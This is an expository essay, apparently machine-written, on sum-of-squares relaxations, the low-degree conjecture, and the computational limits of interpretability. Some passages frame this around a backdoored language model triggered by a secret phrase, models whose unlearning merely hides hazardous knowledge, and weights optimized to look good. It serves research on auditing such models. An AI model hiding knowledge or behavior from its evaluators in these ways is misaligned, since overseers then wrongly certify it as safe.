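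Changing the activations, as Ehrlich and colleagues did, would test whether the network uses these estimates. Suppose researchers change the estimates so that a₁ is certain to equal both b₁ and b₂. Degree-2 SoS then requires a₂ to agree with b₁ exactly as often as with b₂, as in the stock-picker example, but degree-2 Sherali-Adams doesn't. If the network's other estimates didn't adjust, they would fit Sherali-Adams better than SoS.

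If a network works like a relaxation of increasing degree, more layers or rounds of message passing should also eliminate its mistakes in order of the degree needed to rule them out. SoS rules out this conflict at degree 4, so the network should stop making this mistake while conflicts that need a higher degree remain. We would not expect an ordinary posterior with random errors to improve in that order.

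## Whether sum-of-squares captures what efficient reasoning can infer

A reasoner with limited time can still use any fast method, so a good model of its beliefs should include everything that fast methods can infer. Sum-of-squares (SoS) seems to meet this standard on many well-studied problems, such as planted clique. But on some problems, simple algorithms find contradictions that SoS misses even at a very high degree. For years, the known exceptions seemed to depend on exact data and to disappear with a little noise, but results from 2025 and 2026 show that some of them survive it.

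### Two hierarchies, two sets of beliefs

Suppose a reasoner working on a maximum cut problem suspects that neighboring vertices tend to fall on opposite sides of the best split. The largest cut value that a relaxation allows measures how strong this suspicion can be without failing one of the relaxation's checks.

Any division of a five-vertex ring into two groups cuts at most four of the five edges, or 80%. Degree-2 SoS can assign vectors to the vertices so that neighbors are 144 degrees apart, which gives each edge a 90.5% pseudo-probability of being cut. Goemans and Williamson proved that the true maximum cut is always at least about 0.878 times the degree-2 SoS value. The ring's ratio, 0.884, is close to that limit. Degree-3 Sherali-Adams gives the exact maximum for the ring.

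On a large random graph where each vertex has 10,000 neighbors, SoS is far better:

| | Ring of five | Large random graph |
|---|---|---|
| Best real split | 80% | Just over 50% |
| Sherali-Adams, degree 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Sherali-Adams, degree 3 | 80% | At least 99% |
| SoS, degree 2 | 90.5% | About 51% |

Raising the degree of Sherali-Adams helps surprisingly little. *Integrality Gaps for Sherali–Adams Relaxations*, by Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev, proves that for any ε > 0 there are graphs on which even n^δ levels leave a Max-Cut gap of 2 − ε, where n is the number of vertices and δ is a small positive constant. A Sherali-Adams reasoner could therefore give each pair of neighbors a probability close to 1 of differing, and have a genuine distribution for every set of n^δ vertices, even though a quick eigenvalue calculation shows that almost half the pairs must agree.

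The weakness depends partly on how many edges the graph has. O'Donnell and Schramm (2018), in *Sherali–Adams Strikes Back*, showed that on random graphs with about n^1.01 edges, a constant number of levels is enough to prove that no split cuts more than 50.1% of the edges. For example, suppose a vertex has 100 neighbors that are uncorrelated with one another, and its correlation with each of them is y. Any genuine distribution on these 101 variables must satisfy 100y² ≤ 1, so y is at least −0.1 and each edge is cut with probability at most 55%. In a graph where random walks mix quickly, vertices a few steps apart are nearly uncorrelated on average, so similar local arguments limit the whole cut. When each vertex has a constant number of neighbors, the method still needs a number of levels that grows as a power of n.

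Combining the simplest checks from both hierarchies, degree-2 SoS and the triangle inequalities, fixes the ring of five but doesn't improve the worst case. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) constructs graphs with at most d edges per vertex on which this combination still has a ratio of about 0.878, up to an error that shrinks roughly as 1/d.

So describing a network's beliefs as "a pseudo-distribution" is not very informative without specifying the hierarchy and the degree. For random cuts, degree-2 sum-of-squares is clearly the better model of an efficient reasoner.

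### Parity equations

SoS does much worse on parity equations. With variables of value ±1, such an equation fixes the product of a few variables, for example x₁x₂x₃ = −1. Here is a small system with 15 variables, where i runs from 1 to 5 and the indices wrap around after 5:

oᵢ · oᵢ₊₁ · sᵢ = 1
tᵢ · tᵢ₊₂ · sᵢ = 1, except that the last of these five equals −1

Multiplying the first five equations cancels each o, since each appears twice, and leaves s₁s₂s₃s₄s₅ = 1. The other five give s₁s₂s₃s₄s₅ = −1, so at most nine of the ten equations can hold.

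Degree-4 SoS accepts all ten. To build the pseudo-distribution, we multiply pairs of known equations, cancel any variable that appears twice, and keep the result if at most four variables remain. For example, the two equations that contain s₁ give o₁o₂t₁t₃ = 1. There are 15 such results, one for each shared variable. Any further step leaves at least five variables or repeats a known equation, so the process stops before it reaches the contradiction. The pseudo-expectation then assigns each known product its value, +1 or −1, and every other product 0, as if +1 and −1 were equally likely.

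Squares stay non-negative because the products of at most two variables can be sorted into groups, where two products share a group if the known equations make them equal or opposite. One group contains s₁, o₁o₂ and t₁t₃, which are all equal. If q = a·s₁ + b·o₁o₂ + c·t₁t₃, then Ẽ[q²] = (a + b + c)². When two products come from different groups, Ẽ of their product is 0, so for any combination q of these products, Ẽ[q²] is a sum of squares, one for each group. At degree 6, the deductions can include s₁s₂s₃s₄s₅, and SoS finds the contradiction.

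Grigoriev (2001) and, independently, Schoenebeck (2008), in *Linear Level Lasserre Lower Bounds for Certain k-CSPs*, applied this construction to large random systems of equations with three variables each. With 140 equations per variable, almost certainly no assignment satisfies more than 55% of the equations. Yet a pseudo-distribution whose degree is a constant fraction of the number of variables satisfies every equation.

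The proof has to show that short deductions can't reach a contradiction. Fleming and colleagues explain that in a random system, any contradiction combines at least ηn of the original equations, for some small constant η. Each deduction combines two equations, so some intermediate equation must be derived from between ηn/3 and 2ηn/3 of the originals. In a set of that size, at least 0.4 variables per equation appear exactly once and so can't cancel. The intermediate equation therefore contains a number of variables proportional to n, which is too many for the pseudo-distribution to track.

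Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds the contradiction with about n³ simple operations. For 1,000 variables, that takes a computer seconds at most, so a reasoner who knows the method would not hold the SoS belief.

The same pseudo-distribution is easier to defend for logical formulas. A clause with three literals is true whenever an odd number of them are true, so satisfying the corresponding parity equations satisfies every clause. In a random formula with enough clauses, the best assignment satisfies only slightly more than 7/8 of them, but no known fast method can prove that they can't all be satisfied when the number of clauses is proportional to n.

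### Networks that compute parities

A network that learns parity doesn't necessarily go beyond what low-degree SoS can infer. For example, a network could read 50 bits in turn and store the parity so far in a unit p, so that pₖ = pₖ₋₁xₖ. Each step involves only three variables, so if the inputs are known, low-degree SoS can follow the whole calculation. But a relaxation that includes only the 50 inputs and the final output has just one relation, which involves all 51 variables, and at low degree it treats them as independent coin flips. The same is true of modular arithmetic with a running total, such as adding hours on a clock. The degree an analyst needs therefore depends partly on which activations the relaxation includes.

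Working backward from a layer's output to its input is harder. Suppose each of a layer's 140,000 units outputs the parity of three randomly chosen bits from a 1,000-bit input, and an analyst wants to know whether any input can produce a particular pattern in that layer. For a random pattern, this is the random parity problem again. Gaussian elimination would quickly rule the pattern out, but low-degree SoS could not. Similarly, a network that had learned to solve such systems of parity equations would compute facts about them that no low-degree pseudo-distribution captures.

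Ordinary training may rarely produce such a network. Gradient descent mostly uses averages over batches of examples. Statistical-query algorithms use only averages, and under mild conditions they are essentially equivalent to low-degree tests, as *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) notes. If a target is the parity of many bits, every average over fewer of those bits is uninformative. This suggests that low-degree methods could describe what networks learn better than they describe efficient algorithms in general. The argument is not conclusive, because precise gradients on small batches carry more information than a statistical query, and intermediate steps in the training data can make a long parity easy to learn.

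### Lattice methods

Real-valued data can have hidden exact structure too. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) studies points in d dimensions that look Gaussian except along one hidden direction. Along that direction, each point's coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, depending on its cluster. Earlier work had shown that low-degree SoS fails at this task even with far more than d + 1 points, but a lattice method succeeds with d + 1.

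For any d + 1 points in d dimensions, there are weights λᵢ, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the points 0. Each point's coordinate along the hidden direction is yᵢ, the +1 or −1 that marks its cluster, so the same weights give Σ λᵢyᵢ = 0. In two dimensions, three points might have the weights 0.5772, 1.4142 and 1.9914. The only choice of signs that makes these add up to 0 is 0.5772 + 1.4142 − 1.9914, or the same with all signs reversed, so the first two points are in one cluster and the third is in the other.

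With 101 points there are 2¹⁰¹ sign patterns, too many to try. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm finds the right one in polynomial time by searching for a short vector in a lattice, a regular grid built from the weights. It needs very precise weights, and its standard guarantee requires a number of bits that grows roughly as d².

The method fails with even a tiny error. If each of the 101 hidden coordinates were off by about 10⁻²⁰, billions of wrong sign patterns would bring the sum as close to 0 as the right one does.

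*Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) considers a broader version of this problem. The data are Gaussian in every direction except one, where they follow another distribution whose first k − 1 moments match the Gaussian's. About n samples in n dimensions contain enough information to find the direction. But under mild conditions on the hidden distribution, SoS can't rule out such a direction in purely Gaussian data with fewer than about n^(k/2) samples, even at a degree that grows slowly with n. For example, if we blur the two clusters into narrow bell curves and keep the overall variance at 1, k is 4 because the first three moments match and the fourth doesn't. In 1,000 dimensions, SoS then fails below around a million samples, although around a thousand contain enough information to find the direction.

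For smooth distributions like this one, SoS roughly matches the best known efficient algorithms, which also need about n^(k/2) samples because blurring the data stops the lattice method from working.

### The low-degree conjecture

Such examples led to a hypothesis that low-degree methods capture all efficient reasoning about noisy data. Samuel Hopkins gave it a precise form in a 2018 thesis. The conjecture compares a null distribution Q, such as a graph whose edges are independent coin flips, with a planted distribution P that has some hidden structure. The low-degree advantage measures how well a polynomial of degree at most D can tell them apart:

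Adv(D) = max over f of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| / (standard deviation of f under Q)

Suppose P doesn't depend on how we label the vertices, and the advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c) for some c > 0. Replace each edge, with some fixed probability, by a fresh coin flip. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time test can then reliably tell the two distributions apart. A broader version is that a bounded advantage up to degree D rules out all tests that take less than roughly n^D time.

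The idea grew out of pseudo-calibration, which uses low-degree averages from a planted distribution to build SoS beliefs. Calculating the advantage is much easier than proving an SoS lower bound, so researchers often do that instead, but the two can give different answers.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted the broader version with error-correcting codes. A random straight line y = ax + b modulo 7 illustrates the idea. Its values at any two points are independent and uniform, so a test that uses only two values at a time can't distinguish them from independent random values, even though any two values determine a third. With higher-degree polynomials, a test needs more values at once to detect the pattern, yet good decoders can recover the polynomial even when most of the values are wrong.

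Buhai and colleagues hid such a code in a graph and shuffled the vertices. The low-degree advantage is exactly 0 up to degree n^(1−O(ε)), where ε is the noise rate. But an algorithm can find the code in n^(O(log n)) time by guessing which rows to decode. That is far less time than the conjecture predicts, though still more than polynomial.

They also constructed random matrices that low-degree polynomials can't distinguish but whose largest eigenvalues differ. The null distribution has dependent entries, so the conjecture doesn't cover this example. Degree-2 SoS can prove a tight bound on a matrix's largest eigenvalue, so the example isn't a failure of SoS either.

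### Algebra that survives noise

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) also refuted the original version of the conjecture. Mao gives each vertex a hidden vector of bits and computes each edge from the vectors at its two ends, using one random formula modulo 2 for the whole graph. Any small set of vectors is linearly independent, so any small set of edges looks like independent coin flips.

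The test chooses about log n anchor vertices and √n others. For each of the others, it builds a matrix column from the bits that record which anchors the vertex is joined to, along with products of those bits. In a random graph, the columns are almost certainly linearly independent modulo 2. In the planted graph, the bits and their products come from low-degree polynomials, so the columns lie in a space too small for them all to be independent. The test distinguishes the two cases by using Gaussian elimination to check whether the columns are independent.

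This use of elimination tolerates noise because each column depends on few edges. Suppose the test uses 50 anchors and 1,000 columns on a graph with a million vertices, and noise replaces 1% of the edges. Each column stays unchanged with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The roughly 600 unchanged columns still contain the dependence, and the noisy ones can't remove it. For large enough graphs, the test works at any sufficiently small constant noise rate and takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

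Mao's theorem is about low-degree tests, but *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on which SoS also fails. It constructs systems of parity equations in N variables, where the variables in each equation form a regular geometric pattern. Any small set of equations still involves so many different variables that SoS fails up to a degree of nearly N. But the patterns also make the list of right-hand sides a codeword from a well-studied code, so a decoder can tell these systems from random ones in polynomial time, even after noise flips a third of the right-hand sides. The systems are unusual in having more equations than any fixed power of N, and the paper's version with polynomially many equations needs much less noise and an unproved assumption about the code.

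*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives an exception that doesn't use codes. The problem is to find a low-dimensional subspace that contains an unusually large share of the data points. The paper's efficient algorithm works where the low-degree method predicts hardness, and it tolerates noise. It uses the fact that a spread-out cloud of points rarely has many points close to one such subspace. The problem doesn't satisfy all of Hopkins's conditions, but it is a more natural statistical task than decoding a shuffled graph.

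### What low-degree evidence still rules out

Researchers have since proved parts of the conjecture. In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) considered strings of bits whose order doesn't matter. They proved that if the low-degree advantage is close to 0, then after a little noise is added, no test can tell the planted strings from random ones, however long it runs. The proof uses the fact that only the number of 1s matters. For Gaussian matrices, they ruled out only tests that count one small pattern, such as triangles.

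Chen and Li (2026), in *Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests*, extended this to eigenvalues. They compare a planted matrix with a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries. If the low-degree advantage vanishes for degrees up to a large enough multiple of log n, then no test that uses only the eigenvalues can succeed once a fixed amount of Gaussian noise is added. A polynomial-time test that uses the eigenvectors sometimes can, because a code like Mao's can be hidden in them.

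Nobody has found a general condition that excludes all the exceptions. Mao suggests that such a condition would have to rule out algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) treats the conjecture as a working hypothesis only for the models it studies. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) still regards low-degree hardness as convincing evidence for natural problems.

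### Are activations noisy?

A defender of pseudo-distributions can now claim only that noise removes most of the exceptions that arise in practice. Noise does severely weaken ordinary elimination. If each parity equation is wrong with probability 1%, a combination of 500 equations is right with probability (1 + 0.98⁵⁰⁰)/2, or about 50.002%, which makes it almost useless as evidence.

But the theorems assume independent random changes to each observed value, and activations mostly don't change that way. With the same input and the same arithmetic, a network gives the same activations every time. Noisy inputs don't help either, because a unit that always equals the product of nine others still does when the input is corrupted. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is closer to the required noise, but developers normally turn it off when they deploy a network.

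Networks commonly store activations in 16 bits, which keeps only a few significant digits. The lattice method's guarantee in 100 dimensions requires thousands of bits, so rounding destroys the kind of structure the method relies on. Rounding does not affect a parity relation among units that are clearly on or off.

An analyst's instruments can add noise. Suppose a probe reads each on/off feature correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The parity of three readings is then correct 86.5% of the time, but the parity of 50 is correct only 50.3% of the time. This analyst could barely detect parity relations among many features, so a low-degree model would lose little by leaving them out. This reason for omitting them doesn't apply to an analyst who reads the weights and exact activations.

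The defense is stronger for a network's beliefs about the world. Photographs, speech and text contain much irregular variation, so a network that relied on long exact relations among pixels would often be wrong. The defense is weaker for networks that work on code, arithmetic or logic puzzles, where the data can be exact.

### From constructed examples to trained networks

These gaps come from random or specially built problems, while training produces weights that are neither random nor chosen to fool a relaxation. Some network certainly has each kind of gap. For instance, two ReLUs are enough to compute the parity of three input bits whose sum is s:

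parity = s − 2·relu(s − 1) + 2·relu(s − 2)

This equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A single hidden layer can therefore encode any of the three-variable parity systems above. But this doesn't show that training on ordinary data would produce such a layer.

The theorems are also asymptotic. The constant η in the parity proof can be so small that the guaranteed degree is too low to be informative for a layer of a few thousand units. However, analysts can rarely run more than degree 2 or 4 on a whole layer, and degree 4 already fails on the system with 15 variables. A small group of units with similar relations would therefore be enough to mislead the analyst.

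Tests on the network itself are better evidence than a theorem about random problems. The verification experiments described earlier show that training can greatly change the size of a gap. But they concerned worst-case inputs and mostly used linear relaxations, so they don't show how large the gaps would be for SoS.

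## What the limits imply for interpretability

Suppose an analyst suspects that a language model has a backdoor, a mechanism that makes it misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The analyst could try to find the mechanism, certify that none exists, or estimate how often the misbehavior occurs. A hardness result for one of these tasks may not apply to the others, and integrality gaps are mainly an obstacle to certifying.

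On a random graph with a million vertices, finding, certifying and estimating differ in difficulty. A fairly large clique is easy to find by starting with any vertex and repeatedly adding one that has an edge to every member so far. Each addition roughly halves the number of candidates, so the clique reaches about 20 vertices before no candidates remain. Certifying that the graph has no very large clique is much harder, and the planted clique results showed that low-degree SoS fails at it. Estimating how common small cliques are is easy. About one in eight sets of three vertices forms a triangle, and checking 10,000 random sets estimates that share with a typical error of 0.3 percentage points.

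### What an integrality gap blocks

To certify with sum-of-squares (SoS) that a network never shows a behavior, an analyst takes the constraints that describe the network, adds a constraint that the behavior occurs, and looks for a refutation, which is an SoS proof that the constraints contradict each other. If a pseudo-distribution of a given degree satisfies all the constraints, no refutation of that degree exists, even if the behavior never occurs.

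A gap can't make a relaxation rule out a mechanism that the network has. If some input triggers the mechanism's behavior, that input's activations satisfy every constraint. A gap also doesn't prevent good estimates of averages. In the three-unit network described earlier, the relaxations allow an output of 1/2, but the true output is 0 on every input, so a single sample gives the right average.

Finding a mechanism can still be hard for other reasons. Confirming that the 100 members of a planted clique are all joined to each other takes only 4,950 look-ups, but finding them is much harder. SoS lower bounds are some evidence of this kind of difficulty, with the exceptions in the previous section.

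### Explaining a single decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies questions about why a classifier with yes-or-no inputs made a particular decision. It compares decision trees, perceptrons (which add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold) and multilayer ReLU networks by whether an algorithm can answer these questions fast, meaning in polynomial time.

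| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Do any k inputs settle the decision? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are missing, how many ways of filling them in give a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

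A "yes" answer to an NP-complete question comes with evidence that is easy to check, such as the k changes. For a coNP-complete question, the easily checked evidence supports a "no" answer, because one counterexample is enough. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are probably harder than either kind. Even after someone names k inputs, checking that they settle a network's decision is coNP-complete.

ReLU networks are hard to analyze because they can compute any logical formula. For example, relu(1 − x) computes "not x", and relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) is 1 only if all n inputs are 1. Combining such units gives a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input satisfies a given formula. Finding an input that produces a 1 then means solving the formula, certifying that the output is always 0 means proving the formula has no solution, and calculating how often the output is 1 means counting solutions.

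The hardness result on counting concerns rare behavior, which makes it less discouraging than it looks. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the number of "yes" inputs for every ReLU network to within a small percentage of the true value. Such an algorithm would have to distinguish no solutions from one solution among 2ⁿ possibilities. But 2,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the share of "yes" decisions with a standard error of at most one percentage point, whatever the network computes.

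For perceptrons, the count can be approximated efficiently, and an exact count is feasible if the weights are small whole numbers. Barceló and colleagues also found some evidence that depth matters. For networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, assuming a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse.

### Finding circuits

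Interpretability researchers usually want to know which parts of a network produce a behavior. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons, and it is sufficient if it reproduces the behavior without the others. Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and four hidden units:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₃ = relu(x₁ − x₂)
h₄ = relu(x₂ − x₁)

The network outputs 1 when h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is at least 1/2, which happens exactly when the inputs differ. Units h₁ and h₂ are sufficient on their own, and so are h₃ and h₄. Of the 16 subsets of units, six give the correct output on all four inputs. An analyst who removes only h₁ sees no change in the outputs and might wrongly conclude that h₁ does nothing.

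Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many questions of this kind for multilayer ReLU networks. Some of them are much easier to answer for particular inputs than for every possible input:

| Question | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
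| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Can fixing at most u neurons at a set value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Can copying at most k activations from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Do some k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
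| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| How many sufficient circuits of limited size are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which neurons pass a threshold on every example of a concept and on no other example? | Fast | Open |
| Which circuit is sufficient and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Fast | Open |

(Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ in which "yes" and "no" swap places.)

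The hard questions remain intractable even for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation for finding the smallest sufficient circuit, unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. But an analyst can translate the NP-complete questions into logical formulas and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice. The analyst can also limit the problem. If only 20 neurons might fail, for example, the analyst can try all of their roughly one million subsets on a given input.

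The last question in the table asks for what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. To find one, an analyst can list the neurons in any order and remove them from the top. The output is correct with none removed. If it is wrong with all of them removed, then at some point removing one more neuron must change it from right to wrong. Binary search finds such a point among a million neurons in about 20 runs. The neurons left just before that point form the circuit. It may include many neurons it doesn't need, but the analyst has identified at least one that it does need.

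Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on behavior, mostly finds circuits like this. That would help explain why its circuits often have superfluous parts. A circuit that works on a test set may also fail on other inputs, since finding one that works on every input is a harder problem.

### When several explanations fit

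The four-unit network has two good explanations. One is that it uses h₁ and h₂ to check whether at least one input is 1 but not both. The other is that it uses h₃ and h₄ to check whether either input is larger than the other.

The same ambiguity can arise in trained networks. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers swap activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Several different algorithms can pass this test perfectly on one network, and a single algorithm can match several different parts of the activation space.

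A set of pseudo-distributions also contains many candidates that pass the same tests, but the uncertainty is about the distribution of the hidden units rather than about which explanation of the network is right. Suppose the four inputs to the small network are equally likely. An analyst can then list the exact joint distribution of all four hidden units, which rules out every other distribution or pseudo-distribution over them, but both explanations still fit.

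An analyst could instead use probabilities for uncertainty about the circuits, for example by giving each of the two pairs a weight of one half. This is an ordinary distribution, because both circuits exist. A pseudo-distribution would add something only if the analyst were considering circuits that don't exist, such as a sufficient circuit with a single neuron.

### Evidence that trained networks are easier

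Hardness theorems concern the worst case among networks of a given kind, so trained networks may be easier to interpret. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2025 but thought the empirical evidence was against it. Research in 2026 on individual neurons has been more encouraging.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts only because of poor tools and flaws in early architectures. Researchers originally found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret when the model had an improved architecture but the same size and training data.

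Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, and estimates that about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the overall view a working hypothesis.

Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name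 "John" for both a password-cracking tool and the Gospel writer.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a Qwen model that uses only some groups of neurons, called experts, on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

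A neuron with a simple function can still be part of a very large computation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even at one line per neuron, a full account of the largest model's computation on one token would take about 286,000 lines.

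These results mostly help with finding mechanisms. In a follow-up on safety, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. They also tested methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and most appeared to hide it instead. An evaluator who only asked the model questions could have wrongly certified that the knowledge was gone.

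Understanding every neuron in a network doesn't make it easy to prove that the network never does something. In the network that checks a logical formula, every unit has a clear job, such as computing whether clause 17 holds. But if the formula is a large random one with no solution, there may be no fast way to prove that the final unit never fires, and low-degree SoS fails to prove it.

Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behavior. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems that nobody has seen yet. A behavior that occurs once in a billion tokens has almost no effect on average loss, so it could depend entirely on the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed.

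### Compact proofs

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee its accuracy with less computation than testing every input. Suppose a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should name the largest. Testing every input takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. If an analyst discovers that each number affects the answer separately, 4,096 calculations may be enough, one for each pairing of a possible number with a possible maximum. A better explanation can make the proof shorter or its guarantee stronger.

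Parts of the network that the analyst doesn't understand weaken the guarantee. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 points, but 100 unexplained terms can each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. A proof that uses no other information about these terms must allow for a total change of 10, so it fails. But if the terms are independent and equally likely to have either sign, the total is typically about 1, and the model is almost always right. The presumption of independence therefore gives a good estimate here, but not a certificate.

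### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a compromise between proofs and guesses. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits in which every gate can run backward.

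Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

1. For every C with property P, there is a π whose length is polynomial in the size of C and for which V(C, π) = 1.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

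A random circuit could have n² layers of n gates, each of which applies a randomly chosen reversible operation to three bits. If such a circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its possible inputs, property P would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none does, as property P requires, is about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, that is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

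Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. The advice π could just identify the row of NOT gates.

The advice doesn't have to be a proof. For example, a circuit might leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only one output ending in n zeros is then expected, so the chance of property P is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the circuits that have P, even though the same advice would make it accept others that don't.

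This tolerance for mistakes makes the conjecture plausible. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, because any logical formula can be turned into a circuit that leaves the last n bits unchanged if the other bits contain a solution and flips them otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly when the formula has no solution. (ARC states the opposite in a footnote, apparently by mistake.) If the verifier could never accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

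Low-degree SoS can't serve as the verifier. One counterexample is a circuit that leaves its first 2n bits unchanged, adds the parity of three of them to each of the last n bits, and then flips some of the results. An input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros only if its first 2n bits solve n parity equations. If the equations are random and involve only n/140 of the bits, they almost certainly have no solution when n is large, so the circuit has property P. But low-degree SoS can't refute such equations, as the previous section explained. A verifier would also need to recognize Gaussian elimination and every other kind of structure that can produce the property.

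### Doubts about the conjecture

An earlier version of the conjecture failed because a verifier could satisfy it just by testing a few inputs. ARC acknowledges that the current version might also turn out to be true or false for reasons unrelated to explanations. Even if it is true in the intended way, it guarantees only that good advice exists and doesn't provide a way to find that advice. It also concerns circuits with a very surprising property, whereas an analyst may care about a behavior that is only slightly surprising.

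The general principle is also uncertain. The Hadamard conjecture says that a square grid of +1s and −1s with uncorrelated rows exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians came to believe it, but a simple argument for it is hard to find. Anyone who accepts the principle has to expect the conjecture either to be false or to have a simple explanation.

Trained networks raise a further problem, because some of their behavior comes from facts about the world. When a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", nothing in its weights explains why a person has that name. An explanation of the model therefore has to include some facts as assumptions, but it would be useless if one of them were that the model behaves well when people ask it to.

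The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds by treating the data and the model differently. It is willing to learn from samples how often people ask for homework help, for example, because that frequency wasn't optimized to fool anyone. But training may have optimized a model's weights to look good, so ARC wants to explain the model's behavior from its structure. It isn't obvious how to apply this distinction when a model's knowledge and its methods of reasoning share the same weights.

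An explanation also shouldn't contain more than the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might rediscover Newton's theory instead of looking for signs of deception.

### Explaining a network while it trains

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to obfuscate a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The same would apply to a network's finished weights. This is one reason ARC plans to update its advice as the network trains.

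Cammarata gives an example of how much a neuron's history can reveal. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

One way to describe a network is to describe how it was trained. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned without human data, so the rules of its games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the entire training run. ARC suggests that useful advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

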